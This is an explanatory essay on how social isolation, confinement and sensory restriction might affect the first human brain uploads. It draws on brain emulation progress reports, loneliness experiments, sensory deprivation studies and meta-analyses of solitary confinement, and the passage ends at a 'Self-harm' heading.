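# Isolation and confinement effects on the first uploaded humans

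## Who would the first uploads be, and why might they be isolated?

An upload is a person who runs as software after their brain has been scanned. The technology that would produce one, whole brain emulation, would use a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made an upload, and the people who study the problem most closely expect the first to be decades away. The first uploads may be few, cut off from ordinary company, and dependent on one operator who controls their hardware, surroundings and communications.

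Prisoners in solitary confinement, crews who spend the winter in Antarctica and volunteers on mock space missions have all lived in something like that condition. Their experiences are the best evidence available on how an upload might fare. No study seems to have applied this evidence to uploads, so any conclusion drawn from it about them is an inference by analogy.

We don't know whether an upload would feel anything. Isolation could hurt it only if it did, so we will assume for the sake of argument that uploads are conscious.

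### From a brain to a running upload

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three capabilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model of it in a body. Recording requires a living animal and uses electrodes or a microscope that detects neurons lighting up as they fire. Mapping happens after death and leaves nothing usable of the brain. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neuron connects to which.

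Modelling turns the diagram into equations. Each neuron gets a formula for when it fires, and each synapse, the junction between two neurons, gets a strength. Where the scan does not reveal a value, the modeller has to fit it to recordings or guess. A computer then works through the equations in very small time steps. Finally, the model needs an interface, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated place, to supply sights and sounds and turn its output into speech or movement. Everything an upload could see or hear would pass through this interface, which the operator would control.

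A language model trained on somebody's diary might write exactly as the diarist did, but Zanichelli and colleagues class it as a simulation rather than an emulation, because it matches the outputs without reproducing what caused them. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

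By that standard the field is still working on very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and finished ones of the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once; the closest is about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is a cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain. Of its roughly 16,000 cells, people have fully checked 104 neurons. The word "whole" has no settled meaning either, since the report sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons and its own website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets it at 95%.

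Most of the news in 2026 has been about flies. In March the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of over 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body. The brain model came from a 2024 paper, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out, and Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 paper and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report, holds equity in Eon, as the report's website discloses. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, a 2026 paper on the promise and limits of brain models, accepts the 2024 model as a whole-brain model, though one with highly simplified neurons. Other groups have worked on the engineering. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the wiring diagram into the controller of a simulated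 fly's body, and *FPGAFly* (2026) fits 166,700 neurons onto a single reprogrammable chip.

In September, hobbyists used a newly released connectome of a male fly to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded, "We have not uploaded flies." Most of them did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the best-known one, a fly playing a rhythm game, barely used its visual input.

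The closest thing to a model of a human brain dates from 2024, when researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (Schons, 2026, *Building Brains on a Computer*). They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head, at a resolution far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron a fraction of its real number of synapses. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered five minutes of brain time, so the run must have taken about ten hours. No existing model of any animal has all the parts that Schons thinks an emulation needs, among them neuroplasticity, the rewiring through which a brain learns. This matters for isolation because an upload that could not form new memories could not experience a month alone as a month.

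*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes a coarse twin of the mouse brain as feasible within five years and a primate twin as feasible within ten. Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s and the first human one in the late 2040s, but he calls those dates optimistic and says the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first human-scale emulations to be generic, because their makers will have to pool data from many brains. A generic emulation would not be an upload, since it would not continue a particular person's life, and it would have no family to contact. Schons gives no date for the further step of uploading a particular person.

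### Four conditions that come apart

"Isolation" is a loose word, and the studies of prisoners and polar crews measure several different things under it.

Social isolation means having little contact with other people. A lighthouse keeper who sees a supply boat once a month is socially isolated, even if he is content. Loneliness is the distress of having less company, or poorer company, than one wants, so a student in a crowded dormitory can be lonely. Confinement is being unable to leave a restricted place or set of surroundings. A submarine crew is confined, though its members have plenty of human contact. Sensory restriction is a large reduction in the amount or variety of what the senses receive. Someone lying in a dark, soundproof room undergoes it even if they can leave whenever they want.

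Prison tends to combine all four conditions, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes the harm. An upload's operator could separate them almost at will. An upload on a virtual island with weather and birdsong but no telephone would be socially isolated in rich surroundings. An upload in a blank grey test room, with engineers chatting to it all day, would have company but little to see or do. Both would be confined, and confinement is the one condition an upload could hardly escape, because it cannot leave the building that houses its processors.

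### Why there might be few

Cost is the most obvious reason the first upload might be alone. Using a simple extrapolation from current prices, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. His optimistic estimate for the entire first human emulation is in the tens of billions, but he thinks it could easily be ten times too low. Few governments or firms could pay that much, and fewer would pay for a second emulation before seeing whether the first one worked.

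Volunteers are another constraint. Since the scan destroys the brain, the first candidates would presumably be people who had just died or were about to, and who had agreed beforehand. Caution pushes the same way. Nobody could know that the model was good enough until it ran, and a careful operator would start one person and watch for a while before starting a second. (A careless one might not, of course.)

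Then there are the chips. The most detailed public estimate comes from an essay that a pseudonymous author put on an online forum in 2026. It finds that one upload running at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips of the class of the H100, an Nvidia processor for AI data centres, with 20,000 as the central figure. The author then takes a forecast of 40 million such chips in the world at the end of 2026 and supposes that 1% of them run uploads:

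40,000,000 × 0.01 ÷ 20,000 = 20 uploads.

The ends of the range give 40 and 10.

The number of chips needed depends more on memory than on speed. The essay starts with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, at 16 bytes per synapse, or about 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Extra data per synapse for long-term learning raises the total to about 5 petabytes. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so the computer can skip a synapse until a signal reaches it, which greatly reduces computation but not storage. Less precise number formats reduce storage to 3.5 petabytes, the pessimistic case. Deleting the weakest synapses reduces it further, to about 2 petabytes in the central case and 1 in the optimistic case. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 2 petabytes would fill 25,000 of them, a figure the essay rounds down.

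The website of the *State of Brain Emulation* report gives 1 to 3 petabytes and about 10¹⁹ operations a second for a human-scale model. The essay's starting point of 2.7 petabytes and 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second is consistent with both figures, and dividing 1 to 3 petabytes by 80 gigabytes gives 12,500 to 37,500 chips, close to the essay's range. This checks only the arithmetic, because the essay took its inputs from the same report. Schons also arrives at 20,000 processors, but for the simplest possible neurons. The essay starts from more elaborate neurons and reaches that number only after applying its savings, so the agreement gives less support for the estimate than it seems to.

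The synapse count is less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues report 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%, for the neocortex alone, and a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The essay's figure of 170 trillion is near the bottom of that range. If the true count were 1,000 trillion, an upload would need nearly six times the memory, and 1% of the chips would support three uploads instead of twenty. Deleting weak synapses is also risky. The essay acknowledges that nobody has validated it for detailed brain models, and the upload who wakes up might not be the same person. The number of uploads could also be higher than estimated, because the forecast counts chips by computing power while the bottleneck is memory. Some newer chips hold 288 gigabytes, so about 7,000 of them would be enough for the central case.

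The author wrote the essay with the language model Claude Opus 4.6, and says that the ideas are their own and the appendices are mostly the model's work. The detailed derivation of the chip count is in one of those appendices. Its main steps multiply out correctly, but the result is best treated as a rough calculation that no expert has reviewed.

The larger problem with the "twenty uploads" estimate is its date. It is based on the chips of 2026, but nobody yet has a finished scan or a working model to run on them, and by the late 2040s there will surely be far more computing power. The estimate is more useful as a guide to cost. At the essay's price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, running one upload would cost 40,000 dollars an hour, or about 350 million dollars a year. Unless that falls a great deal, an upload's survival will depend on whoever is willing to pay for it.

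### Why they might be cut off

Even a single upload could talk to people around the world over a good telephone line, so small numbers alone would not isolate the first uploads. But an operator would have reasons to restrict this contact, and some obstacles would remain even if the operator allowed it freely.

The first reason an upload might be isolated is security, because an upload is a file, and anyone who copied the file would have a copy of the person. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tie much of the technology's danger to computer security, and they expect emulation to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. An operator who took that seriously would keep the machine off the public internet. This would protect the upload from kidnapping, but it would also cut the upload off from the internet.

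Secrecy could also isolate the first uploads. A firm that had spent tens of billions on a method would not want its first upload to talk freely with outsiders about how the testing went, and a military programme would want this even less. Eon set a small precedent when it made a public claim about its fly but withheld the crucial part, though a single case is weak evidence.

The law might not protect an upload from isolation. If the scan requires a dead brain, the person whose brain was scanned is presumably legally dead, and their estate may already have gone to their heirs. A prisoner has a legal identity and usually some way to reach a lawyer. It is far from clear that an upload would have either, or any legal basis for demanding a visitor.

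A difference in speed could also make conversation difficult. If an upload ran at 1/120 of natural speed, as the Fudan model does, a reply that took it one minute of its own time would reach the other person after two hours. An upload that ran faster than a brain would have to wait for the other person's replies.

The people an upload most wants to talk to may not believe it is the person they knew. A widow who hears her husband's voice from a data centre has to decide whether it is him or a very good imitation. She may already have met software that imitates the dead from their letters. She would need to distinguish, as Zanichelli and colleagues do, between an emulation and a model trained on a diary. Conversation would be a poor test, since both would sound right most of the time. Schons himself places the flawless transfer of a person's identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder".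 If the relatives conclude that he died on the day of the scan, a better connection to the outside world will not restore his marriage.

However, the first upload would be extremely famous, so an operator that wanted investors or public sympathy would have good reason to put them on television. An upload exhibited this way could still be lonely. Whether the first uploads are hidden or exhibited depends heavily on who builds them.

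### The case for a crowd

The best reason to doubt that uploads would stay few for long is that software is easy to copy. Once one upload is running, making another takes more chips but no new scan or volunteer. The economist Robin Hanson based his book *The Age of Em* (2016) on this point. In his scenario, employers copy the most productive emulations until there are billions, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand people. By the forum essay's figures, the number of uploads would grow quickly even without such an economy, since 1% of the world's chips would run 9 uploads at the end of 2025 and 50 two years later.

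Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that the initial population of emulations will be larger if scanning comes before neuroscientists fully understand the brain, though they call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. This is probably because scans, or preserved brains awaiting scanning, would accumulate until brain models were good enough, and many people could then start at about the same time. If scanning is the last technology to arrive, the first upload starts alone.

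Current research gives some support to the idea of a queue. Zanichelli and colleagues see mapping a mammal's brain as a matter of scale and cost, whereas recording all its activity runs into physical limits, and inferring a brain's function from its structure remains unsolved. So understanding how the brain works may well come last. But a queue of finished scans seems unlikely if each costs tens of billions of dollars. A queue of preserved brains is more plausible because fixed tissue can be stored, though each brain would still need its own scan.

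Because scanning is expensive and copying is cheap, the first uploads would probably be many copies of very few people. Their company would be very different from the mix of strangers, friends and rivals that most people live among. Even if others followed quickly, the first person uploaded might be the only one for a year or two, which is a long time.

### Three cases

Three cases cover most of these possibilities, and they differ in ways that the evidence on prisoners and crews can say something about.

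In the first arrangement, one upload runs alone. It may be able to talk to staff or its family, but nobody else shares its situation. This is the cheapest option and, if a cautious operator goes first, probably the most likely starting point. The closest human parallel is a prisoner in solitary confinement.

The second is a crew of six different people who run at the same speed in shared virtual surroundings. Mars-500, a mock flight to Mars, also had a crew of six. These uploads have company, but they did not necessarily choose one another, and none of them can leave. At Schons's prices, the six scans would cost tens of billions of dollars each. The crew would also need 120,000 chips, based on the forum essay's central figure.

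In the third, several copies of one person run together, a kind of group that no prison or polar station has ever held. Six copies need the same 120,000 chips as a mixed crew of six but only one scan, so an operator who wanted to spare an upload from solitude could do so for a fraction of the price. The copies begin with identical memories, including the same spouse and childhood, and start to diverge as soon as they run.

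## What do loneliness and an empty environment do to a mind?

Prison takes away company and stimulation together, but laboratory experiments can remove them separately, which helps psychologists tell the harm of loneliness from the harm of an empty environment. In some experiments, volunteers were shut alone in comfortable rooms full of puzzles. In others, they were left lying on a bed with their eyes and hands covered. These experiments lasted hours or days, and the volunteers could stop when they wanted, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of a year alone.

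### The loneliness loop

*Perceived Social Isolation and Cognition* (Cacioppo and Hawkley, 2009), the most influential account of how loneliness affects thinking, describes loneliness as a signal that works like pain. Just as pain makes people take a hand off the stove, loneliness makes them repair their ties to others, which they needed to survive for most of human history. The signal is useful if the lonely person can act on it. If it lasts too long, it starts to distort how they see other people, which makes them lonelier.

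Suppose an operator cuts an upload's evening call from an hour to twenty minutes because the cooling system needs repair. The upload already has too little company, so it unintentionally watches for signs of rejection. It notices the shorter call and forgets the engineer's apology. It decides that the staff are tired of it, and the next evening it is curt. The engineer, who used to enjoy these calls, now finds them difficult and sticks to technical questions. The upload takes this as proof that it was right, asks for fewer calls, and becomes lonelier than it was before the first call was shortened.

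Cacioppo and Hawkley propose that the loop also involves the body. In their account, constant watchfulness raises stress hormones and disrupts sleep, which weakens the self-control that might have stopped the lonely person from being curt.

Some of the links have decent evidence. In one study that Cacioppo and Hawkley describe, researchers beeped people nine times a day for a week and asked about their latest contact with others. Lonely people found their conversations more negative and less satisfying, and worse moods and more bad conversations tended to follow the bad ones. People also grew more anxious, feared criticism more and treated others more coldly when experimenters made them feel lonely.

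The rest of the loop depends on lonely people watching for social threat, but the evidence for this is weaker. Cacioppo and Hawkley relied partly on the emotional Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word while trying to ignore its meaning. If a word such as "rejected" distracts lonely people, they should be slower to name its colour. Cacioppo and Hawkley cited a conference presentation whose result fitted the theory. Restrepo, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information*, pooled four datasets with 414 people and found no such effect. Lonelier people were not reliably slower overall (p = 0.51), and the kind of word made no reliable difference (p = 0.43). The task itself seemed to work. In the three datasets that included the ordinary Stroop task, people took about a tenth of a second longer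 when the ink did not match the colour the word named.

This doesn't refute the theory, because people can be watchful in other ways. Restrepo and colleagues point to eye-tracking studies in which lonely adults looked sooner at threatening social scenes, and to a spoken Stroop task in which a negative tone of voice did distract lonely listeners. *Preliminary ERP evidence of the impact of loneliness on Stroop interference* reports a late-emerging electrical brain response to negative social words in lonelier people. But *Investigating trajectories linking social cognitive capacity, bias, and social isolation* calls the support for this kind of mechanism rather limited and the findings contradictory, which seems fair.

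An upload that thinks its operator is reading its letters may well be right, unlike most lonely people who think their neighbours are whispering about them. If it is right, its mistrust is not a bias, and reassurance would do little for it unless the operator stopped reading the letters.

The loop depends on how people see their company, which is only loosely related to how much company they have. Cacioppo and Hawkley describe a study of 823 older adults without dementia at enrollment. The lonelier ones declined faster on several kinds of mental test and were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease, even after the researchers allowed for how many people they knew and how often they went out. The size of their social circle had no such effect. (Cacioppo and Hawkley concede that early dementia might itself make people lonely.) An operator who logged six visitors a week would therefore know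 very little about whether its upload was lonely.

Expecting to be alone may do harm too. In experiments, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues gave people a personality questionnaire, then falsely told some of them that they were likely to end up alone in life. These people did worse on a reasoning test than people told to expect other kinds of misfortune. They could still memorise by rote, but they attempted fewer logic problems and made more mistakes. Large attempts to replicate Baumeister's best-known work, on self-control, have found little or no effect, so these results call for some caution. If they hold, a newly started upload could be harmed in the same way, because it would have good reason to expect to be alone.

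### Ten hours in a room

The first day of isolation is easier to test. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova (2020) and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 40, excluding anyone who lived alone or was already lonely. Each person came in on three days. On one day they spent ten hours alone, from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., on another they went ten hours without food, and on a third they did neither. The order varied between participants.

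The isolation room had an armchair, a desk and a full fridge. Volunteers handed over their phones and got puzzles, drawing materials and games such as Tetris. They could read only texts without social content, which ruled out novels. Their one link to the outside was a messaging channel for emergencies and food deliveries. By the evening, 36 of the 40 said they were lonelier than in the morning. They were also less happy and wanted company more, even though they had known exactly when the isolation would end. Their average rating for wanting company was 66 out of 100. After fasting, their average rating for wanting food was 80, and those ratings varied less from person to person.

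Each session ended with a brain scan, during which the volunteers looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and, for comparison, flowers. The researchers focused on a small part of the midbrain that is rich in dopamine-releasing cells and responds when hungry people see food or addicts see drugs. When they defined this region by anatomy, pictures of social activities produced no stronger response after isolation than after fasting (p = 0.50). The response was stronger after isolation when they instead used the spots in each person's midbrain that reacted most to reward and novelty (p = 0.01).

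Neither measure showed a response significantly above the ordinary day's. The clearer change was in the response to things the volunteers had not gone without. After a day alone with plenty of food, pictures of food had less effect than usual. Tomova and her colleagues suggest that going without something narrows a person's interest to that thing. They also trained a program to tell a hungry person's response to food from their response to flowers. When they tested it on responses to pictures of company after isolation, it was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it was also right 53.4% of the time on the ordinary day. The comparison with hunger therefore rests mostly on what the volunteers said they felt. The scans are compatible with it but are weaker evidence than the paper's title implies.

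In another result that fits the loop, volunteers who had been somewhat lonelier before the experiment wanted company less after ten hours of isolation than the others did, and their midbrains responded less to pictures of it. Long loneliness may reduce the desire for company, or people with less desire for it may be more likely to become lonely; the experiment can't distinguish between the two. If loneliness does reduce the desire, an upload that has stopped asking for visitors may be in worse shape than one that keeps asking.

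Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, ran a similar experiment in Vienna, in which 30 young women spent eight hours alone. On a 100-point scale, their loneliness averaged 13 points higher than on the comparison day. They were also more tired, about as much as when they went without food, though hunger affected them almost twice as strongly as loneliness did. The researchers also followed 87 adults through their ordinary days during a COVID-19 lockdown and found the same drop in energy on days without company, but only in people who lived alone or were very sociable.

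The comparison day in the laboratory is the part most relevant to uploads. The women were alone in the same kind of room with the same things to do, and their only company was a half-hour phone or video call with friends or family every two hours. With these four calls, loneliness still rose, but by about 1.2 points an hour instead of 3. *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, a study of 40 people aged 16 to 19, also found less loneliness when participants could go online during their hours alone. An upload could have company from people with bodies only through a screen, so it is encouraging that this kind of contact helps at all.

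The same kind of experiment provides some indirect support for the idea that isolation makes people watch for threats. *Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents* used teenagers' own ratings and the sweat on their skin to measure how they learned to fear a signal that preceded something unpleasant, and found stronger learning after up to four hours alone. The ordinary session always came first, though, so part of the change might come from having taken the test before. The participants were also teenagers rather than adults, and learning to fear a signal is very different from distrusting a friend.

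### Does loneliness cause depression?

Nobody can assign people at random to a year of loneliness, so for longer periods researchers follow people who are lonely already and see what happens to them. The difficulty is that depressed people often withdraw, so depression could be causing the loneliness. One way to separate the two is to measure both repeatedly and fit a pair of equations:

depression next time = a × depression now + b × loneliness now

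loneliness next time = c × loneliness now + d × depression now

Here b is the extra depression that loneliness predicts after adjusting for how depressed the person already was, and d is the extra loneliness that depression predicts after adjusting for how lonely the person already was. *Does loneliness cause poor health or vice versa?* applied this method to survey data from several European countries and found that both b and d were positive, with b larger every time. So loneliness and depression each predict a later rise in the other, but loneliness predicts depression more strongly. In 2009, Cacioppo and Hawkley described the evidence for the path from depression to loneliness as mixed.

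The association also holds in people who are already ill. *Longitudinal associations between loneliness and outcomes of Common Mental Disorders (CMDs)* pooled studies that followed patients over time and found that depression tended to be more severe and last longer in lonely patients. It also cites an earlier review of the general population, in which lonely people were more likely to become depressed later.

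None of this proves that loneliness causes depression. A man whose wife dies may be lonely within a week and depressed three months later. In the statistical models, his loneliness would appear to cause his depression even if her death had caused both directly. The laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided who was alone on which day, but they produced only a bad mood that probably lifted the same day. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that long loneliness causes some depression, but they don't show how much. They also come from people who could at least try to find company, whereas an upload could do so only if its operator let it.

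### Goggles and cardboard cuffs

In 1951 psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began to study what happens to people who have almost nothing to see, hear or touch. One practical worry behind the research was that people who watched unchanging radar screens for hours often missed what they were looking for. Bexton, Heron and Scott published the best-known results in 1954. *Twilight of the Brain*, a Time magazine report from the period, describes how students earned 20 dollars a day, good money then, to lie on a soft bed in a soundproofed, air-conditioned cubicle. They wore translucent goggles that let in only a foggy glow, and thick gloves under cardboard gauntlets that dulled their sense of touch.

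The volunteers left the bed only for meals and trips to the toilet, and few lasted more than two or three days. They found it hard to concentrate, lost track of time and place, and did worse on several mental tests than they had before going in. Many hallucinated, usually seeing dots, lines or simple patterns at first, and some went on to see whole scenes. One student saw a procession of squirrels marching across a snowfield with sacks over their shoulders.

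Other laboratories built their own versions, including one in which volunteers floated underwater in a face mask, and most also found that people thought less well afterwards. By the end of the decade, many psychologists accepted that a healthy mind needs varied input and starts to deteriorate within days without it.

### The emergency alarm

In the early 1960s Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe noticed how alarming sensory deprivation experiments looked to the people taking part. Volunteers often had to pass a psychiatric screening, sign an intimidating release form and learn where the panic button was. After this, a student would expect something terrible to happen, and might feel it happening. Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested this idea by keeping the precautions and leaving out the deprivation.

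Researchers put 20 male students, one at a time, in a small, well-lit office for four hours. It had a desk, two comfortable chairs, a sandwich and an optional task of adding numbers. The student could walk about and hear traffic, voices and birds. For ten of the students, the experimenter wore a white coat and asked about fainting and dizziness. A tray of drugs labelled "Emergency Tray" stood in view, and each student signed a release form and learned to use a red button marked "Emergency Alarm". The other ten met a man in business clothes who told them they were the control group. They had no red button but could knock on the window to get out.

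The students with the alarm reported far more symptoms than the controls. Some said the walls were wavering or objects on the desk were moving. After the first hour they grew restless, and Orne and Scheibe thought they looked almost tortured. One pressed the button and gave "disorganization of senses" as one of his reasons. Most of the controls looked relaxed, although one was upset enough to knock on the window three minutes before the end. On tests that earlier researchers had used to show the effects of sensory deprivation, the group with the alarm did worse on 13 of 14 measures.

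The experiment was small, and Orne and Scheibe used a lenient threshold for significance, accepting any difference that chance would produce one time in ten. Six of the 14 measures met that threshold, whereas chance alone might have produced one or two. The experimenter also knew which group each student was in, which could have biased his impressions. But he is unlikely to have invented the whole gap in symptoms, and Orne and Scheibe did not think the students were faking. They believed the students felt real discomfort because they expected to.

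They showed that the way researchers set up such experiments could account for a good deal of the McGill results, but they did not show how much. As they acknowledge, nobody in their experiment underwent sensory restriction, so they did not show that it is harmless.

Later research on voluntary restriction suggests the same. The Canadian psychologist Peter Suedfeld studied volunteers who lay in dark, quiet rooms for up to a day, and found that most tolerated it well and many enjoyed it. He and his colleagues replaced the name "sensory deprivation" with "restricted environmental stimulation", or REST. Its best-known form is the flotation tank, a shallow pool of warm water salty enough for people to float in without effort. They usually float for about an hour and come out relaxed. *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* (Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill,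 1991) describes REST as widely regarded as beneficial. However, people who pay to float are not a random sample, and they know they can get out.

Later work does support some of the McGill findings. Mind Hacks' *hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009), a post on a psychology blog, describes an experiment in which volunteers reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood after a short stay in a deprivation chamber. People who were prone to hallucinate in daily life had much stronger distortions than the others. However, the researchers gave the volunteers a panic button, which Orne and Scheibe had explained in 1964 can itself suggest such symptoms. The blog also mentions a 2004 study in which healthy people saw things after wearing a blindfold for 96 hours. Suggestion is a less likely explanation over four days, and people who go blind sometimes see patterns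 and figures too, with no experimenter to suggest it. A brain that gets no visual input probably does start to make its own images. Whether this is frightening seems to depend largely on what the person expects, how long it lasts and whether they chose it.

### An island and a grey room

An upload alone on a virtual island would have plenty to see and hear. If the analogy with human volunteers holds, it should not hallucinate from lack of sensory input, but it would probably be lonely by the first evening. Tomova's volunteers had games and reading matter, and nearly all of them still got lonelier. Over months, the main danger would be depression. If Cacioppo and Hawkley are right that loneliness and mistrust reinforce each other, the upload might also come to mistrust the few people it did hear from, as some members of polar crews do. It might also grow attached to things on the island. Cacioppo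 and Hawkley cite experiments in which lonely people attributed more of a mind to pets and gadgets, so an operator should not take an upload's affection for a simulated animal as a sign that the upload is well.

The upload in the grey test room has the opposite problem, with engineers to talk to but little to look at. It would probably be bored and find it hard to concentrate, and it might lose track of time. After some days it might see patterns on the walls, especially if the person had been prone to hallucinations before the scan. Its symptoms would be milder than the McGill students', since even a grey room has corners and shadows, and conversation is a kind of stimulation. But company might not protect it completely from loneliness. *The Longitudinal Interplay Between Loneliness and Depressive Symptoms During Late Childhood* found that more bored children tended to be lonelier later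 on, though those children had ordinary lives, so the parallel is loose. A crude interface could also make the company worse, if the upload could hear the engineers but not read their faces.

An empty environment should be easier to fix than a lack of friends. Once the interface can carry a detailed scene, drawing a garden would cost very little compared with running the upload.

When a student at McGill saw squirrels, nobody suspected a fault in how his brain was built. If an upload in the grey room says that the walls are moving, the cause might be the empty room or a fault in the emulation, and the two need different repairs. One test is to move the upload somewhere more interesting for a few days and see whether the reports stop. The staff would do well to be casual about it. The first upload will already have signed a frightening release form, and worried engineers asking every hour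 about hallucinations could encourage such reports by suggestion, as the emergency tray did.

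## What does solitary confinement do to prisoners?

Prisons keep some people alone for months or years against their will, unlike laboratory volunteers, who can go home. The United Nations Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners, known as the Nelson Mandela Rules, define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day "without meaningful human contact", and as prolonged when it lasts more than 15 days in a row. The rules prohibit prolonged and indefinite solitary confinement, along with dark or constantly lit cells. They allow shorter spells only as a last resort and with independent review, and they require health staff to visit the prisoner every day. The rules are a General Assembly resolution, so they do not bind governments.

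Prisons often use other names for solitary confinement, including "the hole", "supermax", "special care unit" and "calming down room" (Association for the Prevention of Torture, 2024). In *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types by their purpose. Disciplinary confinement punishes a broken rule, administrative confinement removes people whom staff find hard to manage, and protective confinement keeps a prisoner safe from other prisoners.

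### A day in the cell

A prisoner in solitary typically spends 23 hours a day in the cell and gets one hour for exercise and washing. Every trip outside the cell requires restraints and several guards, so prisons deliver many services at the cell door instead. *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010) mentions meals, library books, education programmes and mental health care. Newer prisons hold family visits by video, so guards don't have to escort the prisoner, but this leaves the prisoner more isolated. In some cells the lights stay on all night and the prisoner can't turn them off.

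*The Impacts of Solitary Confinement*, a brief from the Vera Institute of Justice, lists the symptoms that prisoners and clinicians report: anxiety, depression, insomnia, anger, paranoia, obsessive thoughts, trouble thinking, oversensitivity, loss of identity and sometimes psychosis. Some writers treat these as a single condition, "SHU syndrome", named after the security housing units where they observed it. The psychologist Craig Haney is probably the best-known advocate of the view that solitary confinement does serious harm. In *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2018), he calls the findings "strikingly consistent since the early nineteenth century".

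Much of this evidence comes from interviews with prisoners who may not be typical. Haney said in PBS's *Solitary Confinement Is a Tried and True Torture Device* that he often needed a court order from a lawsuit to enter these units. He tries to choose a representative sample, but prisoners who know about a lawsuit have a reason to stress their suffering. Interviewing only isolated prisoners also doesn't show whether they are worse off than other prisoners. The American Public Health Association's *Mass Incarceration Supplement* describes a study in Washington State in which half of the prisoners in solitary had significant symptoms of depression and anxiety, but such symptoms are common throughout prisons.

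### What a difference of 0.45 means

*Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) includes only studies that compared isolated prisoners with others in the general prison population. It covers 13 studies of 382,440 prisoners, about 23% of whom had spent time in solitary. Nearly all were in the United States. Only five of the studies, with 4,517 people, measured symptoms in a way that let the researchers pool the results. In those five, the isolated prisoners had more symptoms, with a standardised mean difference of 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.61).

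A standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out scores are. It lets researchers combine studies that used different questionnaires. Suppose prisoners in ordinary units average 50 on a symptom scale, with a standard deviation of 10. A standardised difference of 0.45 would mean that isolated prisoners average 54.5.

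The two groups still overlap so much that you could not reliably tell from a person's score where they had been living. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 82% of the area under the curves coincides. The average isolated prisoner scores worse than 67% of the prisoners in ordinary units, compared with 50% if isolation had no effect. If you picked one prisoner at random from each group, the isolated one would have more symptoms 62% of the time.

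The same shift matters more at the severe end. If only 10% of prisoners in ordinary units exceed a high cut-off, moving the whole curve by 0.45 would put about 20% of isolated prisoners above it.

Luigi and colleagues found similar differences for particular kinds of symptom, with 0.41 for depression and anxiety, 0.38 for hostility and 0.35 for psychotic symptoms. One of the five studies included only prisoners with mental illness, and excluding it raised the overall difference to 0.51. A standard test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, was positive (p = 0.023). Luigi and colleagues reply that it would take 820 negative studies to cancel the finding, but this is a weak defence because they assume that the missing studies found no difference on average, rather than a difference in the opposite direction. The true overall difference may be somewhat lower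 than 0.45.

### Who gets sent there

Giguère and colleagues pooled five studies with 27,455 prisoners and found that those with a mental disorder were more likely to be placed in disciplinary confinement, with an odds ratio of 1.23. A prisoner with a psychotic disorder may miss roll call or shout at a guard, and staff with little training may take this for defiance.

An odds ratio of 1.23 means that if 20% of healthy prisoners go to isolation, about 23.5% of prisoners with a disorder do. The ratio was higher for personality disorders (1.66) and severe mental illness (1.31), while common disorders such as anxiety made no reliable difference. An earlier meta-analysis that included all three types of confinement found a larger ratio, 1.62.

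Giguère and colleagues also reviewed six studies of the effects of disciplinary confinement, but the data were too different to pool. One small study compared ten men in disciplinary confinement with ten in administrative confinement and ten in the general population, and found the most distress in the first group. In another small study, which had no comparison group, 40% of 55 prisoners who had no mental disorder beforehand had to move to a psychiatric unit during their punishment. A much larger study of 36,360 people in Denmark found that those who had been in disciplinary confinement were more likely to receive mental health care over the next three years than those who had received a fine or a warning.

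### Self-harm

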